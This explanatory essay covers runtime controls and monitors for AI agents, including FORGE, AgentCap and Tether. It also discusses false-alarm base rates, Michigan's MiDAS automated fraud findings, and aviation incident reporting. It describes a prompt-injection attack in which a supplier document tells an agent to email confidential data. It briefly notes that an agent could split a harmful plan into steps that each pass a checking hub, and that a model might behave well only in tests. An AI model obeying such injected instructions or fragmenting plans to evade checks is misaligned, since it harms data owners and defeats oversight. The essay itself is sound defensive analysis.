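*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that decides on one action at a time. It has two paths. The observation path records messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to earlier events that may have influenced it. The enforcement path holds a proposed action while it checks the relevant facts from that record against written rules.

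Their main example is an agent that summarises a supplier's document and sends the summary by email. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to email an outsider. Sending email is normally fine, so a check of that action alone might not find anything wrong. The rule in FORGE looks further back:

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

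An event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event, and the label for secrets spreads the same way. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file, so nobody has to judge whether the agent was deceived or malicious.

In a small trial with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, an agent with only a written warning against leaking data sent the secret file in all five attacks. With FORGE, it never sent the file and still completed all five harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, a larger set of tests, Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE with a defence that repeats the user's request to the model. Adding FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

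One likely reason for this large loss is that FORGE treats everything in a model's message history as a possible influence on its next message, so taint spreads widely. However, the effect depends on the rules. In simulated airline customer service, where success includes following company policy, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns an explanation, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

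Unlike Shajari's prototype, FORGE formally guarantees that actions forbidden by the rules do not happen, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate and complete. If the observation path misses the link between the confidential file and the email, the enforcement path will let the email through. The guarantee also covers only what somebody has written as a rule. FORGE as described does not lower an agent's standing authority after repeated blocked attempts, so a company that wants this has to add it.

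### Letting a model read without letting it decide

Some facts that a rule needs exist only in ordinary text, like an approval recorded in a note on a change request. In *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority*, Besanson (2026) has an AI model read the note and report only what it states, such as whether it records an approval and on what date. Ordinary code then works out whether the approval is valid, for example by checking that it falls within the 30 days before the request.

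The model gives each possible answer a score, and fixed thresholds turn the score into true, false or unknown. Besanson sets the thresholds on separate data, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The system accepts an answer only if it is the only one marked true. Otherwise, the system marks the field unknown and refuses the request.

This makes it possible to limit the effect of misreadings. For each field *i* that the model reads, let *e*ᵢ be the probability that the system accepts a wrong value and *u*ᵢ the probability that the field is unknown. Then

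P(the verdict changes) ≤ Σ (*e*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ)

P(a refusal becomes an approval) ≤ Σ *e*ᵢ

The second sum leaves out *u*ᵢ because an unknown field can only lead to a refusal. Suppose a payment depends on two such fields, with error rates of 1% and 2% and unknown rates of 5% and 10%. Misreading can then change at most 18% of verdicts, and can change at most 3% from refusal to approval. The bounds hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

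Besanson tested the design on artificial documents with two models, Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 21,000 verdicts, 13 changed from refusal to approval, all on three records that Besanson had deliberately made contradictory. In one, the approval had expired, so the right verdict was refusal, but Besanson had added a comment that the approval log was empty. Jev's output followed the comment, and because the rules allowed that request when no approval existed, the system approved it. The requirement for exactly one true answer should catch such contradictions, but it fails when the model gives a high score to only one of the two statements.

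Wrong refusals were far more common. Even with clear documents, Haiku's readings led the system to refuse 45 of 700 requests that it should have approved or would otherwise have approved. When Besanson removed or contradicted 30% of the statements, the number rose to 103. Sending unknown cases to a person avoids many of these refusals but creates work. With Haiku at that noise level, the system could decide only 41% of requests alone.

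In Besanson's design, the model only answers a question whose answer can be checked, and the rules are open to inspection. In exchange, the owner accepts many refusals or many referrals to staff. The claim that the model's output never carries authority is true of the architecture, because the model cannot issue a verdict. But the model's reading determined the outcome in the 13 wrong approvals.

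### Checking the facts instead of the agent

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, leaves the agent's behavioural record out of the decision entirely. The paper compares this to medicine, where a pharmacy requires proof of certain facts, such as a valid licence, before it dispenses a controlled drug, but does not examine the doctor's reasoning.

In this design the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It first declares what it intends to do, and a central hub gives it a unique number and a list of the facts it must prove. The agent then collects signed statements from independent services. Each statement includes the number and an expiry time, so the agent cannot use it for another action or after that time. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If the evidence is sufficient, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission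 to do so.

For example, the agent might need statements from three services before it can deploy new software. The first would confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, the second that two reviewers approved the change and left no comments unresolved, and the third that a security scan found no serious weaknesses. The purchasing company could likewise require statements from its order system and its supplier register before a large payment.

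A monitor that sees only the agent's tool calls could not supply these facts, because a payment request can look normal even though the goods never arrived. The design also avoids the problem of a model that behaves well only in tests, because no permission depends on past good behaviour.

But signed statements, like signed logs, can be false. If the supplier register contains a fraudulent company, the hub will accept the register's confirmation. Facts can also change between the statement and the action, although a short expiry time limits the damage. The hub also cannot detect an agent's purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each meet the requirements. Monitoring across many actions might reveal the plan, so monitoring and the hub's checks can complement each other.

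Because the design leaves out an agent's record, an agent with three confirmed breaches faces the same requirements as an agent with none. A company could change this by also requiring a signed statement about the agent's recent conduct, but the monitor's errors would then affect permission again. Salfeld-Nebgen provides a working demonstration and two examples, but does not measure how often the design stops harmful actions or delays proper ones.

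### When the monitor decides anyway

All of these designs can separate the components and still leave one of them in control. Suppose the purchasing company installs a monitor, a policy engine and an enforcement point, and its only rule is to block any payment the monitor reports as a violation. The monitor has no formal authority, but its output alone decides whether a payment is blocked. If it has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the company will block 2% of proper payments and let through 10% of improper ones. Connecting the monitor directly to the bank would give the same result. Systems that cut permissions automatically when a risk score crosses a threshold have the same structure.

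The result changes only if the policy uses information that the monitor did not. Suppose a clerk checks each alarm against the purchase order and the supplier's delivery note, and the company blocks the payment only if the clerk agrees with the alarm. If the clerk overturns 95% of the false alarms, the company blocks 0.1% of proper payments instead of 2%. But if the clerk also overturns 10% of the correct alarms, the company blocks 81% of improper payments instead of 90%.

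Requiring human approval does not guarantee that monitoring stays separate from permission. A clerk who sees only the alarm, or has ten seconds to review each one, will probably approve whatever the monitor reports. A careful clerk would also agree often with an accurate monitor, so frequent agreement does not prove there is a problem. The company can learn more by inserting some alarms it knows to be false and counting how many the clerk overturns. If the clerk confirms nearly all of them, the alarms are in effect determining the outcome.

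## What goes wrong when noisy monitoring triggers automatic controls?

If an alarm alone can block a payment or cut an agent's permissions, the company acts on every alarm. When violations are rare, most of those alarms are false, even if the monitor is fairly accurate. A control triggered by one false alarm may also cause another.

### Why most alarms are false

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five general safety rules would raise alarms on AI agents, by replaying recorded runs from the AgentDojo tests through a monitoring program. Each rule requires approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something, paying money or sending data to an outsider. The rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of the runs in which an attack succeeded (1,354 of 1,931) and in 29.3% of the runs with no attack (36 of 123).

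In those two groups of runs, 97% of the alarms were real, but the recordings contain about 16 successful attacks for every ordinary run. Attacks make up a far smaller share of a company's own traffic. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, then in a million runs the rules would flag 701 of the 1,000 attacks and about 292,700 of the 999,000 ordinary runs, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real.

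In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better rates for a monitor that uses a language model to check an agent's commands against a written policy. On two sets of computing tasks, the monitor caught 89.2% of runs containing an attack and raised false alarms on 3.5% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, about one in 40 of the monitor's alarms would be real.

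| Runs that are attacks | Real alarms, general rules | Real alarms, model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24% | 2.5% |

When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Tether, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built, caught every attack of the kinds it can track, with a false alarm rate of 4.7%. At one attack in 1,000 runs, about one in 48 of its alarms would be real, a slightly smaller share than for the language model that missed a tenth of the attacks. For half of that model's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 3.5% to about 0.09%. Sistla and colleagues accept that in ordinary use most blocks will stop harmless behaviour.

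These rates may not hold outside the benchmarks. The language model's false alarm rate was 14.7% on one set of tasks and 1.7% on the other. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, about one in 180 alarms would be real at the higher rate and one in 18 at the lower. Sistla and colleagues also refined the written policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the results are probably better than they would be on new runs.

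The replay study's results vary even more with the agent's job. In its banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs, because making payments is both risky and part of the agent's job. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of ordinary runs. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules could not distinguish approved payments from unapproved ones. A company that logs its approvals would probably get fewer false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the study had only 123 ordinary runs (95% interval: 22% to 38%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their general rules are suitable for sorting cases for human review, but not for blocking actions.

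Even at a low rate, false alarms accumulate over time. If each harmless task has an independent 3.5% chance of raising an alarm, a faultless agent has an even chance of at least one alarm within 20 tasks. A company that suspends any agent after a single alarm will eventually suspend every agent, including the faultless ones.

### A score that falls faster than it recovers

One alternative is to let alarms lower a running score and to restrict the agent as the score falls. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes such a system, which sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the system runs several checks. One is whether a payee's name comes from a source the company trusts. Another compares the agent's trust score, *t*, with the minimum the action requires. If the call passes every check, the system issues a short-lived permission.

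The score lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. After each action it changes as follows:

normal outcome: *t* becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*)

anomaly: *t* becomes 0.7*t*

A normal outcome raises the score by 1% of its distance from a perfect score, while an anomaly lowers it by 30% of its current value. Three anomalies in a row take the score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, the agent loses its authority to change anything. After the third, the score is below 0.3, and the system revokes all the agent's permissions and isolates it.

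Slow recovery prevents an attacker from cancelling out misconduct with a handful of harmless actions, but it also makes false alarms more damaging. The calculations below are arithmetic on the default settings, not results that Suresh and Gao report.

In their example banking policy, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, which is also the starting score. One false alarm lowers it to 0.56, leaving a distance of 0.44 to a perfect score. Each clean action shrinks that distance by 1%, so the agent can pay again once

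0.44 × 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.2

which takes 79 clean actions. A long good record helps less than one might expect. An agent with a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.7 and need 41 clean actions to recover. Since 70% of any possible score is below 0.8, a single false alarm always stops payments under this policy.

Another false alarm can also interrupt the recovery. If the system wrongly labels 1% of clean actions as anomalies, the chance of 79 clean results in a row is about 45%, so more often than not the agent has another setback before it regains permission to pay.

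Over a longer period, the average score depends on the balance between losses and gains. Let *q* be the share of a faultless agent's actions that the system labels as anomalies. The expected change in the score at each action is 0.01(1 − *q*)(1 − *t*) − 0.3*qt*. Ignoring isolation, the average settles where that change is zero:

average *t* = 0.01(1 − *q*) / (0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*)

An agent that never does anything wrong would average about 0.77 when the false-alarm rate per action, *q*, is 1%, 0.39 when it is 5% and 0.23 when it is 10%. The last of these is below the threshold for isolation. To average 0.8, the agent could have no more than about one false alarm in 120 actions.

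The rates in the previous section cannot go directly into this formula because they are measured per run, and a run usually contains several actions. They do suggest that a false alarm rate of 1% per action is plausible.

### When refusals count as misconduct

AgentCap also treats its own refusals as anomalies and lowers an agent's score for each one, because an agent looking for gaps in the policy will run into many refusals. That makes sense if the agent caused the refusal, but a low score can also cause one.

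Suppose the purchasing agent from earlier sections starts with a score of 0.8, and the monitor wrongly labels one of its payments an anomaly. The score drops to 0.56. When the agent tries to pay the next invoice, the system refuses because the score is below 0.8. That refusal counts as a second anomaly, so the score drops to 0.392. The agent tries once more, the system refuses again, and the score drops to 0.274, at which point the system isolates the agent. One false alarm and two ordinary attempts to pay an invoice have the same effect as three acts of misconduct.

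The log then contains three anomalies, although the monitor made only one mistake. Anyone who judges the agent by that count will think its record is worse than it is, and a company that uses the log to decide how much authority to restore will restore too little.

An agent can avoid this spiral if it stops trying to pay. AgentCap returns the reason for each refusal, so a capable model may well switch to other work. It would still need 79 clean actions of other kinds, such as reading invoices and checking balances, before it could pay again. An agent that does little except pay invoices might take a long time to complete that many.

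AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks in Suresh and Gao's tests. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1%, and on the newer GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. Agents under attack completed about the same share of tasks with AgentCap as without it. On InjecAgent, another set of attacks, AgentCap again cut the success rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o, but the agents completed noticeably fewer tasks. When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points across the two benchmarks.

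Suresh and Gao also tried 23 settings of the trust score, varying the starting score, the thresholds and the speed of loss and recovery. In every setting, the system isolated the agent after between one and ten anomalies and never refused the legitimate request included in each trial. But the trials assumed that the anomaly labels were correct, so they did not test what happens to an honest agent when the labels are wrong. The results against attacks also cover the whole system, including its checks on payees and on combinations of permissions, so they do not show how much the trust score contributed. A company could keep those checks and use a gentler trust score, or none.

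### An accurate alarm about the wrong thing

If a monitor detects something only loosely related to the harm, the control it triggers can block harmless actions even when the monitor makes no errors.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that make a change to a database after somebody else has altered the data. Some alterations make the agent's planned action unsafe, such as a failed validation of the file it is about to publish. Others don't affect safety, such as a new entry in an audit field. The study tested three automatic checks on 1,600 harmless alterations each. The first check blocked the agent's action after any change anywhere in the system, so it stopped the action in all 1,600 cases. The second looked for a new version number on the relevant record and stopped the action in 80% of cases, while the third tested the safety conditions themselves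 and never stopped it.

All three prevented every unsafe change that the researchers had declared in advance. The version checks therefore added no safety in those cases, even though they detected changes with perfect accuracy. The version number in Shajari's trading example has the same weakness.

A broad check has an advantage when nobody has listed all the dangers. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the declared conditions, and the check on specific conditions missed all five. An organisation that blocks on any discrepancy protects itself against some dangers it did not foresee, but it also stops a lot of legitimate work. Michigan's unemployment agency went further and treated a discrepancy as proof of fraud.

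### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process unemployment claims. MiDAS followed fixed decision rules, which the agency called logic trees, so it was not an AI system in the current sense. The agency used it to find and punish fraud, and this is one of the best-documented cases of a noisy monitor triggering automatic penalties.

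*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the agency's website had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS had no means of determining intent, but if no reply came in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the error was unintentional.

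The system then issued notices ending any current benefits and demanding repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and arranged for the claimant's tax refunds to go to the state. If that was not enough, the agency took money from the claimant's wages. In many cases, no employee was involved between the first discrepancy and the collection of the debt.

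Claimants could fail to answer the agency's questionnaires for many reasons. By treating a missing answer as a violation, the agency turned what Brömme calls an "unknown" into a "violated". It often posted questionnaires to online accounts after people had stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to log in. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, had already moved when the agency mailed a questionnaire to her old address. The agency seized $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She conceded that she had misreported her earnings but said it was a mistake. She later signed a settlement that admitted fraud.

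Replying did not always help. The agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014, and he protested within the time limit, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it examined the information he had sent, concluded that he had been eligible for his benefits, and returned the money.

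The most complete figures come from the unemployment agency's own review, summarised in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). Staff re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of them. Investigators had handled the other 22,589 after the computer opened the case, and the agency reversed 44%. In all, the agency overturned 43,928 findings, according to SBAM, a small-business association, and set out to refund more than $20.8 million.

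The 93% error rate that many accounts quote for MiDAS comes from an earlier review, made public in December 2016, of computer-made findings (Associated Press, 2017). Another figure, 92%, comes from a state audit in which judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 92% is a poor guide to the other cases. The 85% is the better estimate for cases without an appeal because it covers all the computer's decisions in that group.

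These figures are all shares of fraud findings that were wrong. Calculating MiDAS's false alarm rate would also require the number of honest claimants whose records the system checked without accusing them.

### Bad data and missing review

Some of the wrong findings came from the wage data. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earned each week, so the agency averaged the quarterly wages across the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging makes it look as if the person earned $500 in every week, including the eight on benefits, so an honest claim looks like fraud.

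In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was about halfway through its review of fraud cases with staff involvement and had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals were due to the averaging of wages, which the U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. A reversal therefore meant that the agency could not support its accusation, not necessarily that the claimant had done nothing wrong.

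Better review would have prevented many of the other errors. In 15% of the reversals, staff got new information by contacting the claimant. In another 7.5%, the agency had received information after the decision but had not considered it. In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so a finding of fraud could not have been correct.

Across the whole review, including the cases that the computer decided alone, most reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was right about the overpayments but wrong to find fraud. Cleaner wage data would not have prevented this error, because a finding of fraud requires a judgement about intent that the software could not make.

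The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had proposed that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them. CSG also proposed the wage averaging, for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, so its advice contributed to the data fault.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after it introduced them. Its director gave the order after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The following month, a Labor Department official told the director that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system" and needed a full investigation first. The director disputed this reading, but the department formally found a violation in November.

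Appeals did not correct the problem quickly, because many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal, and those who did appeal joined a long queue. The backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016), although that figure included disputes unrelated to fraud.

### What the courts decided

In an earlier federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, Michigan agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. The state later passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

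Bauserman's case also raised the question of compensation. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without the fair process that the state constitution requires. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have denied damages under an older one. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether the allegations were true. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the case ended in a $20 million settlement, and about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused.

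The federal case went less well for claimants. In 2023 an appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (published by FindLaw) that two agency supervisors could not be sued. Only four plaintiffs remained by then. None had lost a benefit they were still receiving, and each had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that a procedure like this was unlawful, and it did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

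The two rulings do not conflict, because they concern different defendants and different laws. Together they suggest that an automatic penalty is most open to legal challenge when it takes effect before those penalised have a real chance to respond. The same concern decided *Bell v. Burson*.

### When waiting does more harm

The best counterargument is that slow controls also do harm. In the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, an alarm came before the final harmful step in 52.4% of successful attacks, typically by a single tool call. An agent can make its next call in seconds, so a person who must read the alarm first will usually be too late. OpenAI's training run in September 2026 continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm.

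Michigan also made the opposite mistake. In April 2020, as claims surged during the pandemic, the agency's leaders asked the governor's office to choose whether to pay quickly and risk overpaying. An audit later estimated that the agency had overpaid $3.9 billion on pandemic-related claims, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). A state legislator accused the agency of paying claims without verifying eligibility. But checking every claim first would have left unemployed people waiting for money during a crisis.

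This is a good argument for checks made before a payment goes out, but it does not justify automatic penalties like those of MiDAS. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and the agency found her guilty of fraud in May 2015. After almost two years, waiting a few more weeks for an employee to examine the file would have made very little difference to the state. But the penalty was $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

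An automatic block is worthwhile if the improper payments it stops save more than the wrongful blocks cost. If one alarm in 40 is real, the company wrongly blocks about 39 payments for every improper one it stops. If stopping an improper payment saves the full 86,400, blocking pays for itself as long as each wrongful block costs less than about 2,200 on average. With one real alarm in 420, the limit falls to about 200. Holding an invoice for an hour probably costs less than either amount, but suspending the agent for a month, with hundreds of suppliers waiting, could easily cost more. Alarms that are nearly all false can therefore justify a short, reversible hold, but they are a poor basis for a lasting loss of authority.

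### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Even a short hold requires someone to decide what happens next, so false alarms also take up that person's time. Suppose the purchasing company handles 5,000 invoices a month, of which five are improper, and uses a monitor with the 89.2% detection rate and 3.5% false alarm rate from the Tether paper. A clerk would receive about 179 alarms, of which four or five would be real. With the rates from the replay study, the clerk would receive about 1,470. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 245 hours, more than one full-time employee can work in a month.

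A clerk who approved all 179 flagged payments without looking would be right about 97.5% of the time. Unless the company later discovered the improper payments, the clerk would see no sign that anything was wrong. After months of this, people come to see checking as a waste of time and approve payments out of habit. The company would then bear the cost and delay of human review but get almost none of the protection. Waiting for repeated alarms or requiring several monitors to agree would remove some false alarms before they reach the clerk, making careful review more realistic.

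In Michigan, by contrast, any habit examiners formed would have been to confirm the accusation. CSG's plan let an examiner agree with the computer without further steps but required a manager to approve any disagreement. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants. Even if the agency never adopted the approval rule, the proposal shows how easily a review process can make agreeing less work than disagreeing.

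Some of the human involvement was also hard to find in the records. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the files attributed the key steps to "batch", the label for automatic processing, and those steps took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) describes a separate bankruptcy case in which a judge found no evidence that the unnamed examiner had considered the claimant's answers.

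Of the cases that investigators handled, 44% were reversed, which shows that human involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable. It does not prove that the investigators approved cases by habit. Staff could use the same logic trees as the computer and relied on the same averaged wages, so a conscientious employee who followed the rules would have reached many of the same wrong answers.

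The comparison with the computer's 85% also does not establish how much the investigators helped. The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them, and those cases may already have been stronger. But the gap is large enough that some of it probably reflects better decisions. An investigator who could have set aside the logic trees, telephoned the claimant and asked the employer for weekly wages would have had a much better chance of catching the remaining errors.

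## Why publish behavioural records without attaching penalties?

An assurance-only design has no rule like Michigan's, which turned each discrepancy into a penalty. There are three arguments for this design. First, people report mistakes more readily if nobody will use the report against them. Second, people manipulate measures that carry penalties. Third, outsiders can find a measure's faults before anyone's rights depend on it. The best evidence for all three comes from aviation and health care, which have used behavioural records for much longer than AI companies have.

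### Reports that the regulator cannot use

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), the accident led to the first American system for reporting smaller incidents. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed with NASA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A federal regulation described in the FAA's *Business Rules* bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

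This is narrower than immunity, although people often call it that. The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source and make a formal finding against the pilot. It then waives the fine or licence suspension only if the pilot meets the conditions in NASA (2021). The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

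Airlines also collect data automatically through Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes. Onboard recorders gather data from routine flights, and analysts search it for signs of danger. Under 14 CFR 13.401, which the FAA adopted in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from programmes it has approved in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

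The rule still allows regulators to act on the data. Under the FAA's earlier proposal, airlines would send the agency aggregate data, which it could use to write new safety rules or remedy problems. A pattern across thousands of flights could therefore lead to a binding rule for the whole industry, even though the agency could not use any one flight's data to fine its pilot.

International aviation law makes a similar separation after accidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives investigators the sole objective of preventing further accidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and regulators may still pursue blame, but only in separate proceedings, according to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from the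 International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The investigating state must publish its final report, within 12 months if possible.

### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark comes closest to a test of the candour argument. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. Christensen recalls that airlines and other operators complained, and that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), air traffic controllers were also failing to report aircraft coming too close together because they feared sanctions.

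In 2001, Parliament changed the law to require aviation staff to report incidents, and those who did not could face a fine. In return, the authorities could not prosecute or discipline them over an incident they reported within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to breach a reporter's confidentiality.

Denmark described the results in a paper to ICAO, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports of operational incidents in flight rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about a quarter of them came from air traffic control and described a type of event that had previously gone unreported. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to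 Christensen.

The reform introduced a duty to report, confidentiality and protection from punishment at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase. The earlier fall is easier to interpret because it followed a disclosure rather than a new penalty. But the old system protected people from neither disclosure nor prosecution, so the disclosure could also have exposed them to prosecution.

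A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can discourage reporting even without punishment. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50% fall in reporting, according to Moxon in Flightglobal.

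Report counts can be hard to interpret even without such shocks. Skeyes, Belgium's air traffic provider, says in *Safety culture* that it received ten times as many reports per 100,000 flights as in 2010. It attributes part of a 62% jump between 2015 and 2016 to a European regulation that widened the list of incidents staff must report. Likewise, if a company logs more AI incidents after a reform, its staff may be more candid, its definition of an incident may be broader, or its system may be worse.

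Denmark's experience supports only part of the assurance-only design, because the Danish authority publishes an anonymised annual summary and analysis rather than the reports themselves. In the United States, an FAA order, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information as Protected* (2003), shields airlines' flight data from public disclosure. Aviation's record is therefore a good reason to share raw reports with a trusted body that cannot punish the reporter, but a poor reason for publishing them.

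### Machines do not choose to report, but companies do

The candour argument can apply even to records that software makes automatically. A payment log records an 86,400 invoice whether or not anyone will face a penalty for it, but a company decides whether to install the logging software, what it records and how long to keep the results.

Programmes to use airlines' flight recorder data met strong resistance. According to AVweb's *FOQA*, people feared that the FAA would punish pilots or airlines, that the public would obtain the data under freedom of information law, and that opponents would demand it in civil lawsuits. AI developers face a similar decision because they choose which tests to run and how thoroughly to search their transcripts. If Anthropic had faced a fine for every incident its own search found, it would have had a financial reason to search fewer transcripts.

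The obvious reply is that the law can require companies to keep records and punish them for hiding incidents. Whether this works depends on how often a regulator discovers what a company has hidden. Suppose reporting an incident costs the company *F*, hiding it costs *C* if the regulator finds out, and the regulator finds out with probability *p*. A company that considers only the expected cost will report when

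*F* < *p* × *C*

If a report leads to a suspension that costs 1 million, and the regulator discovers one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding an incident must exceed 10 million to deter companies from doing so. If the regulator discovers one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 100 million, which could bankrupt a smaller company. Cutting the cost of reporting greatly reduces the penalty needed. If a report costs nothing, even a small chance of a modest fine is enough. Denmark's law takes this approach by penalising the failure to report a mistake but not the mistake itself.

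However, a report usually does a company some harm. Customers may leave, and any restriction on a product costs money even if the regulator doesn't intend it as punishment. Danish air traffic controllers face a milder version of this problem. They are protected from punishment after a report, but their employer may still retrain them, limit the positions they work or withdraw their certification if the purpose is to restore safety. They may lose their jobs as a result.

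The need for candour is a much stronger reason not to fine whoever reports a fault than not to restrict the faulty system. If a clerk at the purchasing company reports that the agent has overpaid a supplier, the company can lower the agent's spending limit without penalising the clerk, and the agent has no career to protect. But candour and enforcement still conflict when the company must decide whether to tell a regulator that could restrict the agent.

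### Targets and terror

The distortion argument applies even when people have to report. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people change their behaviour when they know what the data is for. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines this effect in England's public health service.

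From 2001 the government gave each health organisation an annual rating from zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. It published the ratings, and managers whose organisations did badly could lose their jobs. Critics called the system "targets and terror".

Reported performance improved quickly. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became central to their star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. In hospital emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

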